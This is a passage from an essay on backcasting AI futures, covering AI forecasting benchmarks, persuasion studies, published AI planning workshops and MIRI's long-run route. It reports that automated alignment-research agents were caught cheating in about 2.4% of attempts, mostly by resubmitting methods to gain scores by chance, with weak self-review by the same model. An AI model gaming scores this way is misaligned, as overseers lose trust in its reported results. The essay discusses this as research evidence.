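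### Drafting the future and the route

Language models can describe a desired future within seconds, but it is hard to test whether the description is good. For *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025), two of the authors read 34 AI-written scenarios and accepted 30. They accepted a scenario if it clearly depicted the impacts listed in the prompt, so the test mostly showed that the model had followed instructions.

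AI may help more by letting non-experts write scenarios. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) reports that AI co-writing tools have made it easier for them to imagine and describe futures. With such tools, a farmer at a workshop in Zealand could turn a few notes about biogas into a page as polished as an energy consultant's.

*Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) found that language models planned consistently worse from the goal to the start than from the start to the goal. The researchers then told the models to swap the start and the goal and plan forwards through the swapped problem. Drafting plans in both directions this way and checking them raised success rates by 4% to 24% over forward planning alone. Today's models may no longer have this weakness, but drafting a pathway from both ends is still an easy way to find gaps in the middle.

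A planner also has to know which developments fit together. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) used simulated experts to judge this for an energy transition, and tested the resulting scenarios against random shocks. According to the paper, the marginal cost of such expertise is near zero, which would help regions that cannot afford a panel of human experts. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used generative AI to rewrite scenarios and evaluate them at scale, but more cautiously argues that the method must be grounded in judgements from experts and lay people.

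The best measurements of AI searching for routes come from AI safety research, where the end state is a better-behaved model and the route is a training method. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistaken beliefs. For each, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, and built on the methods that scored best.

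For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to how well they did.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead was luck. The result is still good evidence that AI can search for ways to reach a goal when every attempt gets a score within the hour. A planner in Zealand could use AI this way to design a heating network, because a computer can calculate the cost of each layout, but could not use it this way to win the support of seventeen municipalities.

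### Forecasting the events on the way

A pathway includes many uncertain events, such as a law passing by 2028, and AI has become very good at forecasting some such events. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the cup covers only four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best.

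Metaculus made a stricter comparison in spring 2026, when it set a team of top bots against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bots scored -1.25 (95% confidence interval -4.87 to 2.37), up from -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported similar results from its own benchmark. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and estimated statistically how they would do today. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, criticized this comparison in *Not So Fast*. On some of the benchmark's questions, forecasters can see the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026) calculated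 in *The copier line* that 442 of the forecasters tested did worse than the price they saw. After a correction for the number of tests, neither the AI systems nor the superforecasters beat the market price. Backcasters have no such price for questions like whether Zealand will have enough heat pump installers in 2029.

AI models have also done well at business forecasting. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), compared how well models and people ranked 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. The projects were still collecting money, so nobody could look up the answers. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, while the correlations for 346 managers and three trained investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Combining people's rankings with the models' did not beat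 the best model alone.

Backcasters mostly need harder kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists four that remain weak or unproven, drawing on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute:

- *Conditional* forecasts say what will happen if something else does, such as how many households will have heat pumps in 2035 if the council subsidises them. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.
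- *Causal* forecasts say what the subsidy itself changes. Councils that subsidise heat pumps may simply have residents who would have bought them anyway.
- *Long-range* forecasts take too long to check, so hardly anyone has tested them.
- Forecasts of *AI progress* have been too low every year, whether they came from people or from AI. In summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts as another failure.

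The steps of a pathway are conditional on one another, and the planner chooses them for their effects, often decades ahead. When a pathway involves transformative AI, a single step can require all four kinds of forecast. The cup win is therefore better evidence about next quarter's review than about the pathway as a whole.

### Finding contradictions

The probabilities in a pathway have to be consistent with each other, and those from language models often are not. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely the next day's return on a stock was to fall within various ranges, with a separate session for each question. In one bad case, a model gave a probability of 40.00% to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, which add up to 78.33%, but it gave 81.67% to "one or the other". Somebody betting at those odds could make money whatever the stock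 did, with a set of bets that gamblers call a Dutch book.

The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the money staked for the most coherent model and about 20% for the least. For the main model in the study, it rose when the prompt included a news headline about the company, and when the questions linked two stocks or several days, which is many fewer events than a pathway links.

Planners can use the same test to improve a plan, because it needs only the stated probabilities, not the outcomes. Suppose a model gives a heating law a 60% chance of passing by 2028. In another session, it gives a 65% chance that the law passes by then and enough installers are ready. These figures are inconsistent, because both things happening can't be more likely than the law passing. A program could search hundreds of steps for errors like this overnight, and the planner could then revise those steps. But a plan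 can pass the test and still be badly wrong, because the test doesn't check whether the probabilities are accurate.

### Whether faster planning restores the balance

The best argument for AI advice is that it could help planners keep up with AI. If task horizons double every four months, planners would need to review their plans every 17 days. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. At that pace of review, a plan with 50 uncertain events would need over 1,000 forecasts a year, which would cost more than $10 million. The startup FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars per forecast, so the same number would cost several thousand dollars.

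AI could also speed up corrections. Suppose a heating law takes 24 months, including nine for analysis and drafting, and AI cuts those nine months to one. The law then passes after 16 months, and in that time task horizons double four times instead of six, growing 16-fold instead of 64-fold. The law would still be out of date when it passed, though less so.

A regulator that can change a rule in one month gains much more. If AI also cuts its analysis from nine months to one, its total delay falls from ten months to two, and the growth in that time falls from nearly sixfold to about 40%. Faster planning therefore restores much of the balance only where analysis, rather than voting, building or training people, caused most of the delay.

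### One model's errors and tastes

Averaging ten forecasts improves on a single forecast only if their errors differ. If ten forecasters are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging cuts the typical error by 68%. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the typical error falls to √(0.6 + 0.4/10) = 0.8 of its original size, a cut of only 20%. Averaging a hundred such forecasters raises the cut to only 22%. A planner who consults ten simulated experts that all run on the same model may gain little over consulting one, because their errors may be strongly correlated.

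Metaculus found limits of this kind with real bots. The best bot alone scored -4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around -2. Larger teams did worse, partly because the extra bots were weaker. The developer of the best open-source bot included the model Grok in his system partly because its errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

Models may also tend to favor the same proposals, which matters most for the end state. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the AI-proposed methods against sycophancy used one approach to training, and 95% of those against power seeking used another. The model may not be the only cause, because the agents shared a survey of the literature and could read each other's results. They also switched approach on two other problems when an alternative scored better. But nobody can score a description of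 2050, so a planner who gets the same end state from every session would have no score to show that a different one is better.

AI agents' ideas are sometimes at least as original as people's. An AI judge gave the agents' best method for reducing sycophancy 39 for novelty and the human ideas 36. When the agents had to submit only novel methods, the winning method scored 64. A planner can likewise ask AI for unusual end states and reject familiar ones.

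It would also help if workshop participants wrote down their own ideas before consulting a model. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment with 348 people, using a language model significantly changed how participants pictured a business problem but, according to Csaszar and colleagues, did not necessarily improve their predictions. If backcasting should broaden people's sense of what is possible, as Dreborg holds, then a hundred towns with the same AI-written vision would be a poor result even if people in each town liked it.

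### Persuasive without being right

Planners can usually ask an adviser to explain a recommendation, but the explanation may be convincing without being true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, who had prepared the issues and could earn cash bonuses, moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers.

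AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When AI had to match human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

Many of the claims did not need to be true to persuade people. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

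In these experiments, online participants talked to an AI instructed to persuade them. An official reading a report has more time and may know the subject better. But an official who asks a model to make the case for district heating gives it the same kind of instruction, and will probably get more claims than anyone has time to check. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked people again five to ten months later. A council that signs a thirty-year contract on the day of the presentation commits itself when the effect is strongest. It could ask for the three claims the recommendation depends on, have someone else check them, and vote at a later meeting.

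### Plans that people could not have made

Checking a plan is often easier than making it. A council that could never have designed a regional energy system can still check whether the plan's energy supply meets demand in 2050. It can also compare the plan's predictions for next year with what happens.

Other parts of a plan are much harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI research may look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The risk is greatest in tasks with no clear standard of success, and it exists even if the AI isn't sabotaging anything. Backcasting involves many such tasks. For example, nobody can use a spreadsheet to check a model's advice that Zealand should start with the towns that trust the council most because the others will then follow.

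Chen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by choosing failures that public tests already measure, and by keeping some tests hidden from the agents. Even so, monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the model behind them also reviewed the suspicious cases, so the true rate could be higher.

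Long-range probabilities are particularly hard to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's AI took five minutes to give a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave clear reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds. A reader can check each reason today but not the 7%. It would take at least 50 such forecasts to tell whether events the forecaster gives a 7% chance happen 7% of the time or 14% of the time, and the deadlines for all of them would have to pass first.

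Planners who can't check a step can still limit how much depends on it. Zealand could try the model's advice in two towns before the other fifteen municipalities follow. However, the trial would use up some of the time the council saved by planning faster.

### An adviser with a stake in the future

Energy ministries have long taken advice from utilities that stood to gain from it, and officials learned to allow for that. Allowing for an adviser's interests is harder when officials use AI to make plans about AI. For example, a government that asks a model how strictly to license large models is consulting the product of a company that would need the licence.

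Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could influence contests of persuasion by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They don't show that any developer has biased its models' planning advice, but a slight bias would be hard to detect. The government could also ask a rival company's model, which would expose a bias in favour of one company but probably not one in favour of the whole industry.

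AI also helps shape its own future more directly. In an early study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures in the study. Two of the three authors were affiliated with Anthropic, so they had a stake in whether AI can improve its successor.

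An adviser with no stake in the outcome can still change it. Pérez-Ortiz warns that a forecast can be self-fulfilling if decision-makers act on it. Suppose a trusted AI gives an international agreement on AI a 5% chance, and governments therefore stop working on one. No agreement is reached, and the forecast looks accurate. A good forecaster in 1976 would probably have rated Lovins's energy path very unlikely, and would have been right about supply, partly because nobody adopted the path. Planners can reduce this risk by asking for two probabilities, one if nobody acts on the plan and one if they do. But the second is a conditional forecast, the kind AI had trouble with.

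### Leaving hard questions to better advisers

If AI advice is improving quickly, a planner might leave the hardest questions for later. Suppose a plan made now succeeds with probability 0.5, and a plan made in a year, with better advice, would succeed with probability 0.7. If there is a 0.4 chance that the option closes before then, waiting succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the planner should act now.

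Let *p* be the chance of success now, *q* the chance with better advice and *c* the chance that the option closes before the advice arrives. Waiting gives a better chance of success only if (1 − *c*) × *q* is greater than *p*, which means *c* must be less than 1 − *p*/*q*. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.7, *c* must be below about 29%.

This assumes that success is impossible once the option closes. If a fallback would still succeed with probability 0.2, waiting in the first example gives 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, the same as acting now. For a plan that would succeed with probability 0.5 today, the table gives the highest chance of closure at which waiting is still as good as acting now.

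| Chance of success with later advice | Limit with no fallback | Limit with a fallback of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 57% |

The limit depends heavily on how much better the advice will be. The evidence of improvement is strong for short-range forecasts. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027, and by spring the bots had nearly caught up with them. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement in conditional forecasts. Nobody has shown that next year's model will give better advice about what kind of society Zealand should want. Planners may also overestimate the improvement, because a more persuasive adviser seems better even if its plans are not. If the true figure is 0.6 rather than 0.7, the limit falls from 29% to 17%.

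A planner can also repeat the argument for waiting every year. Suppose the opportunity has a 20% chance of closing each year, and advice would raise the chance of success to 70% after one year and 80% after two. Waiting one year gives an overall chance of success of 56%, which is better than acting now, but waiting two years gives only 51%. A planner who waits should therefore decide in advance when to stop waiting.

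The planner can often do something inexpensive now to keep the option open. If Zealand reserves the land for its heating pipes, and this cuts the chance that the option closes from 40% to 10%, waiting a year succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The council can reserve the land before it knows what will heat the water in the pipes.

A decision can wait if the options will stay open and better advice is likely to change the answer. Zealand doesn't need to decide now which heat pumps to install in 2045 or how to use its surplus electricity in 2050. It could also delay its ban on new oil boilers by a year at little cost, since owners would have to scrap only 5% of the boilers, an average of six months early, to meet the 2050 goal. A ten-year delay would cost 100 times as much.

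Decisions that are hard to undo need more care, because waiting can either keep an option open or let someone else close it. A company that waits before releasing a model's weights can still release them next year, but a council that waits before deciding on a gas-fired power station may find that the utility has already built it.

Planners also have to decide now how they will test AI advice, for example by recording the AI's forecasts and checking them as they come due. Without that record, they would have no good way to tell next year whether the advice had improved enough to justify waiting.

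## What published backcasts of AI futures did about speed and agency

Several groups have used backcasting to plan for AI. Each had to choose how far ahead to look, who would carry out the steps, whether AI would act on its own along the way, and whether to allow for changes to the plan. The best documented exercise is a one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024, organised by the research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute, whose staff supplied historical material.

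### Two futures set in 2045

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot workshop whose 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, policy experts and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had ties to RAND or the Long Run Institute. The participants had no shared picture of a good future with AI and no time to develop one, so the organisers gave them two, both set in 2045.

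In *Rising Choir*, humanoid robots outnumber people about two to one and do more than 95% of daily tasks. The world economy has grown twentyfold. Open-source software called V.O.I.C.E. collects the opinions of billions of people and proposes compromises on anything from a drinking fountain to an international treaty. The scenario rules out AGI, which regulation and technical limits have held back.

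In *The Singularis*, AI-enhanced and unenhanced people live in harmony. AI systems allocate resources and delegate tasks, and people work about ten hours a week. RAND staff edited the first scenario with help from ChatGPT and the second with help from Claude.

The organisers gave each scenario to one group. Participants had to imagine that it was 2045 and that they had written a best-selling book about how AI had, to everyone's surprise, helped humanity flourish. The organisers asked them to describe the key actions of 2025 to 2030, what happened next, and the surprises that helped or got in the way. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed someone from each group as if they were the book's author.

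The *Rising Choir* group spent much of that hour disputing the scenario. They compared V.O.I.C.E. to TikTok, which also shapes public opinion but belongs to a single company, and doubted that a decentralised tool would give enough weight to experts. They also questioned the twentyfold growth, because new technology has not always raised productivity. Some added that China's population might fall to 700 million by 2060, so robots would have to make up for many missing workers.

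The *Singularis* group found a route in which patients with chronic illnesses would ask for treatments that use AI, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually turn into enhancements that went far beyond curing illness. The group asked who would decide which people get enhanced, and what would happen if some of them used their enhancements to become more capable criminals. They also doubted that everyone would enjoy a ten-hour week, since some people get their status from work.

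### After the history lesson

The Long Run Institute presented three cases from the 19th and early 20th centuries: machines that replaced workers, the booms and crashes that came with technologies such as electricity, and monopolies and the laws passed to control them. In the first case, the institute said that wages in the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to catch up with productivity, but noted that some recent estimates show wages rising sooner.

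The groups then had another hour to rework their pathways. The *Rising Choir* group moved on from the flaws of V.O.I.C.E. to whether 20th-century institutions would suit the new technology. They discussed how people have managed complicated shared problems without a state in charge, and how a political or economic shock might push society towards decentralisation. They also noted that such a shock could lead to an outcome nobody wanted.

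The *Singularis* group discussed regulation and investment. They worried that large AI companies could use public fear of AI to obtain licensing rules that keep out smaller rivals, and that governments have few expert advisers who don't work for those companies. When the two groups met again, many participants expected AI to concentrate economic power. Some thought AI services might eventually need regulating like water or electricity. The main policy themes were more flexible regulation and more international cooperation, but neither had a date or a responsible organisation.

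Lempert and colleagues think the history helped broaden the discussion, but they did not formally test this. The groups might have moved on anyway, since they had already spent an hour on their objections and had heard what the other group thought. A fair test would give some groups the history and others only the second hour. Lempert and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for future workshops, along with surveys before and after.

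The history may also have narrowed the discussion. In the afternoon, the *Rising Choir* group argued that AI would change less than some people expect, and would certainly not lead to a singularity, in which AI escapes human control and keeps improving itself. That view may be realistic, but all three historical cases concerned technologies that took decades to spread, so the cases were unlikely to suggest faster change.

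If they ran the workshop again, the organisers would also let participants write their own scenarios, even if it then took two days, and would support the scenarios with more detail and data. They would invite a wider range of people, including ordinary citizens and members of marginalised communities.

### How far ahead, and how fast

The RAND scenarios were 21 years away, about half the horizon of the Zealand energy plan, but they describe much faster change. An economy that grows twentyfold in 21 years expands by about 15% a year and doubles roughly every five years. At each five-year review, a planner would find the economy twice as large as at the previous one, whereas the system in the earlier energy example would be about 10% larger. The *Singularis* group saw a similar problem in its own scenario and expected government to have great difficulty keeping up.

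CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, made the speed of AI progress one of its variables. *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in which 21 experts worked with two futures for 2045. In the fast one, private companies lead research, AI capability grows exponentially and machines replace many workers. In the slow one, governments lead research, capability plateaus near its 2025 level, and AI mostly helps people do their jobs.

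The experts had to work out which policies would give Europe a strong AI sector in each of the two futures, whether or not they wanted that future, so the exercise was a backcast only in a loose sense. One advantage was that they had to plan for a pace of change they might not have chosen.

The fast group disagreed about whether governments could respond before large numbers of people lost their jobs. Some pointed to the New Deal as evidence that governments can act quickly when they want to. Others doubted that democracies could keep up, given their election cycles and old institutions. The group then sorted its proposals by difficulty, rating tax incentives for retraining as fairly easy and sharing out the gains from automation as difficult and slow. Aires Gomes and colleagues conclude that existing institutions were often least able to carry out the policies that seemed most necessary.

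In the slow future, capability levels off in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the leap in FrontierMath scores by September 2026. A plateau could still come, but it would start from a much higher level and might need different policies.

A panel of AI experts in Hungary looked furthest ahead. In summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, they described an ideal 2060 and then set out steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. Their pathway has no checkpoint between 2025 and 2040, and the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, October 2032, falls in the middle of that gap.

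Two other exercises looked only ten years ahead. Foresight Institute's *Two New AI Futures Mapped Out* (2025) presents two pathways to 2035. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 75 registered participants, who imagined the world they wanted in ten years and worked back to how openly developers should share AI models and data. Ten years is short for an energy planner, but task horizons would double between 17 and 30 times in that period if they kept their recent pace.

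### Who was supposed to act

Only the CEPS exercise had an obvious planner, the European Union. Before the experts in the fast group could discuss policy, they had to settle whether the EU would still exist as a coherent political entity in 2045. They also worried that people might trust governments less than companies by then, which would make it hard for any government to redistribute income on a large scale. The experts had no theory of planner persistence to prompt them, yet they questioned both whether the planner would survive and whether it would have the power to act.

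The slow group needed a stable planner even more, because its future depended on governments funding research for decades. Aires Gomes and colleagues note that political systems rarely maintain the long funding cycles and continuity this would take. The group also expected the AI Act to remain central to European regulation, though under pressure from lobbying. Eight months after the report, the EU delayed the Act's high-risk duties.

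The other exercises spread responsibility more widely. The Hungarian panel relied on regulation, expert communities and self-organised local groups. At the openness workshop, participants wanted legislators to require companies to open their models, public bodies to build shared computing facilities, and government buyers to insist on open standards. More than half of those registered were academics, and only about one in seven came from industry, which would have to comply. This may be one reason the proposals were so ambitious.

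Shared responsibility makes a pathway hard to check. If a workshop concludes that "public and private stakeholders" should prevent monopolies, no particular organisation can be held to a deadline. Sharing responsibility may still be reasonable, since no single organisation could bring about any of these futures.

### Whether AI acted for itself

Most of the exercises treated AI as a tool or a delegate. The robots in *Rising Choir* do nearly all the daily work, but under strict rules that forbid remote software updates because of past security problems. The group asked how people would try to game the new systems, but V.O.I.C.E. itself, which summarises what billions of people want and suggests what to do about it, would be in a much better position than any person to influence the result.

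The organisers had decided beforehand to leave out existential risks from AGI because they wanted the participants to think about a good future. CEPS did something similar. Its experts had voted on which conditions were likely to occur together, but its organisers chose whether each future would have global cooperation on AI. They gave the fast future cooperation to avoid an outright dystopia, and that cooperation kept AGI under control. The fast group therefore planned for mass unemployment but not for AI systems that resist the plan. Its discussion mentioned AI agents mostly as something that people might own or governments might hand out.

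The Hungarian panel expected AI to become fully capable of developing itself. It also expected people to keep setting the direction of that development, and treated this as a precondition for everything else. Whether people could do so is one of the hardest questions about advanced AI, so a pathway that assumes they can leaves out much of the difficulty. Participants in the openness workshop likewise imagined AI as a tool that people deliberately develop and govern for social ends.

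In its Tool AI pathway, the Foresight Institute proposes limiting AI's agency and considers whether powerful systems that assist people, but have little freedom to act alone, could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Its other pathway, d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), prioritises technologies for protection and coordination. The institute based both on interviews with experts and several rounds of feedback.

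Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), a podcast with one of the two people who wrote the pathways, presents them as alternatives to a race towards AGI. This lets readers argue about whether companies would give up agents, which is harder when a scenario just states that AGI never arrived. The evidence since then is discouraging, because Anthropic has handed much more of its research to Claude. Keeping AI as a tool would now mean reversing a trend, and possibly slowing AI development.

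### Changing the route

The RAND groups revised their pathways once, in response to new information about the past. A planner in 2030 would mostly react to new events, so asking a group to imagine that its pathway had failed by 2030 would have been closer to that planner's problem.

The Foresight Institute came closest to checking its pathways continuously. It worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about milestones in both pathways, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. A sharp drop in the forecast for a milestone would give readers an early sign that the pathway was failing, but someone would still have to decide how to respond.

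The CEPS slow group proposed trying out AI in one sector at a time, sharing the results, and using them to steer later research. This is a sensible way to revise a route, but it suits the slow future much better than the fast one, where a model might be out of date before anyone finished evaluating it.

The openness workshop's organisers deliberately avoided seeking consensus, so some proposals contradict each other. One group wrote that openness "is not voluntary; it is compulsory" but also wanted systems closed where this would protect marginalised communities. Participants also proposed both legal protection for open developers and liability for foreseeable harm. Smith and colleagues see these tensions as productive and expect people to keep negotiating them. Continued negotiation works for laws and funding rules, which people can change, but less well for released models, which nobody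 can recall. The participants' proposal to allow for withdrawing models has the same problem.

### OpenAI's dated goals

OpenAI has set two dated goals for its own research, though it does not call them a backcast: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, so whether OpenAI met its goal depends a good deal on how much help an intern is allowed.

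The second date came only 18 months after the first, and a single company, OpenAI, is responsible for both and has its own staff and computers. AI is also supposed to do some of the work, since an automated intern would help build the automated researcher. OpenAI can change course quickly, as it did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned release. But it also decides whether it has reached a goal, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

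OpenAI's goals specify only what an AI system should be able to do, while the backcasts specify only what kind of society should result. If OpenAI meets its second goal on time, the RAND scenarios will still be 17 years away, and neither describes how an automated AI researcher would change the years in between. Someone planning for 2045 could at least add OpenAI's date to the pathway and ask which later steps would still make sense.

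| Exercise | How far ahead | Who was to act | What AI did along the route | How the route could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND workshop (2024) | 21 years, to 2045 | Government and business, in general terms | Worked for people, with AGI ruled out in one future | One revision, after the history |
| CEPS exercise (2025) | 20 years, to 2045 | The EU and its member states | Replaced or assisted workers | Trials and evaluation, in the slow future |
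| Hungarian panel (2022) | 38 years, to 2060 | Regulators, experts and local communities | Developed itself under human direction | No set procedure, but steps for three dates |
| Tool AI and d/acc pathways (2025) | 10 years, to 2035 | Many different groups | Assisted people, with limited agency in Tool AI | Public forecasts of milestones |
| Openness workshop (published 2026) | 10 years | Legislators, funders, developers and communities | Served as a tool | Continued negotiation |
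| OpenAI's goals (not a backcast) | 18 months between the two dates | OpenAI | Does part of the research | OpenAI decides |

### What five exercises can show

Five backcasts are too few to show how people usually backcast AI futures, and they are also connected. *Rising Choir* came out of a competition held by Existential Hope, the Foresight Institute programme that later published the two pathways. One of RAND's organisers had taught the competitors how to build scenarios. Staff of the Future of Life Institute took part in the CEPS workshop and contributed to the pathways. Governments and companies may also run unpublished backcasts, which could be more specific about who does what.

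The sample shows that careful organisers can run a backcast about AI without settling how fast AI will change things or who will still be in charge. It can't show whether any of the exercises led to better decisions. Finding out would require comparing the participants with similar people who planned without backcasting, and some results would not be known for decades.

The exercises did better as aids to imagination. The *Singularis* group started with an improbable civilisation of enhanced humans and traced it back to an ordinary event, a patient asking for treatment. The CEPS fast group moved from discussing how to redistribute money to discussing whether to redistribute computing power, AI agents or robots instead. The Tool AI pathway gave people who dislike the race to AGI something specific to argue for. None of this depends on the dates being right, and Dreborg would probably have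 counted it as success.

But the *Rising Choir* group had no reason to ask what to do if AGI arrived in 2032, because they knew from the handout that it never would. RAND could repeat the workshop with a third scenario in which AGI arrives, and see whether participants choose different actions for the first five years.

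## Aiming for an intermediate state instead of a final one

An intermediate state is a condition short of the final goal from which people can still reach many good futures. The planner works backwards from it, as they would from a final goal, and leaves the rest of the route to whoever is in charge by then. Participants in RAND's workshop spent much of their time disputing a description of 2045 that other people had written, and they could have avoided some of that by working back from an intermediate state.

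Suppose Zealand's councils can't agree on how to heat the region in 2050. They could instead aim to have hot-water pipes under every town by 2035, built to take heat from any source. A later council could feed the pipes from heat pumps, biogas plants or a data centre. Today's councillors don't have to choose between these or still be in office in 2050.

A nearer goal improves the plan only if reaching it makes the rest of the route easier. With the illustrative hazard of 0.1 a year, a planner has a 45% chance of lasting eight years and a 5% chance of lasting thirty. If a successor takes over after eight years and faces the same hazard for the other 22, it has an 11% chance of lasting, so the chance that both last is still 5%. If an easier route raised the successor's chance to 50%, for instance, the chance that both last would rise to 22%. The pipes could have this effect because digging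 up the streets is slow, and later councils would not have to do it again.

### Four requirements

A good intermediate state meets four requirements:

- *It is reachable.* People can get there by steps they have the means to take, within the time they are likely to keep hold of the plan.
- *It is recognisable.* People who disagree about the final goal can still agree on whether they have arrived. An inspector can check for pipes, but nobody can check whether a region is "ready for the energy transition".
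- *It is stable for long enough.* It has to last until people have chosen the next step and carried it out. For an 80% chance of lasting ten years, the yearly hazard can be at most about 0.022.
- *It is open to correction.* If it turns out to be a mistake, people can change it or leave it, even when those who run it would rather they didn't.

Stability and openness conflict, so constitutions are hard to overturn quickly but can be amended through a slow procedure. An intermediate state likewise has to withstand accidents and force while still allowing people to change it by a considered decision.

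### Working back from the end of the danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published an unusually explicit piece of backward reasoning about AI. MIRI (2017) began with a good long-run future, asked what the likeliest way to it was, and repeated the question for each answer until it arrived at something people could do at the time:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is and brings it about.
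2. Before that, a stable period gives people time to gain the knowledge and judgement they need to decide well.
3. Before that, somebody ends the "acute risk period", in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. They use some technology that reduces the risk.
5. AGI systems that work only on specific tasks help to develop this technology.
6. Developers build an AGI that reliably does what they intend and has only the capabilities the job requires.
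7. A careful project has a technical lead over its rivals and understands how its system works inside.
8. Researchers steer early towards kinds of AI that are easier to understand and control.

MIRI did its own research on the eighth step. It wanted a stable period before any final choice because it expected that anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of the best future would make catastrophic mistakes.

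Some readers took the list for MIRI's organisational plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well. MIRI was inferring the most plausible route rather than choosing one, as a backcaster does, and it accepted that there were others. Even the most plausible route can be unlikely. Steps 2 to 8 contain eight conditions, since step 7 has two. If each has an 80% chance of holding once the ones before it are in place, the chance that all eight hold is only 17%.

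MIRI later changed most of the route. In 2023 it made policy its first objective, and hoped that humanity might take on a huge project to end the acute risk period. Its leaders now favoured a global pause, followed by work on enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people could solve the technical problem. After six years, much of steps 4 to 8 had gone, but the third step, the intermediate goal, remained. One small organisation is only weak evidence that intermediate goals last longer than the routes to them.

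However, the third step is hard to recognise, because a year without a catastrophe could mean either that the danger has passed or that it hasn't arrived yet.

*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in 2024, is a three-phase plan for governments. In the first phase, countries pass laws and set up institutions that prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states. In the third, scientists develop the foundations for transformative AI that people can control. Miotti and colleagues want countries to coordinate this response because they see dangers in one country imposing it on the others.

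An 80% chance of holding for 20 years requires the chance of failure to be about 1.1% each year. The four AI commitments described earlier all ended or changed within two and a half years. The international institutions would therefore have to be set up early in the 20 years, while the national laws were still in force.

### Higher ground and waystations

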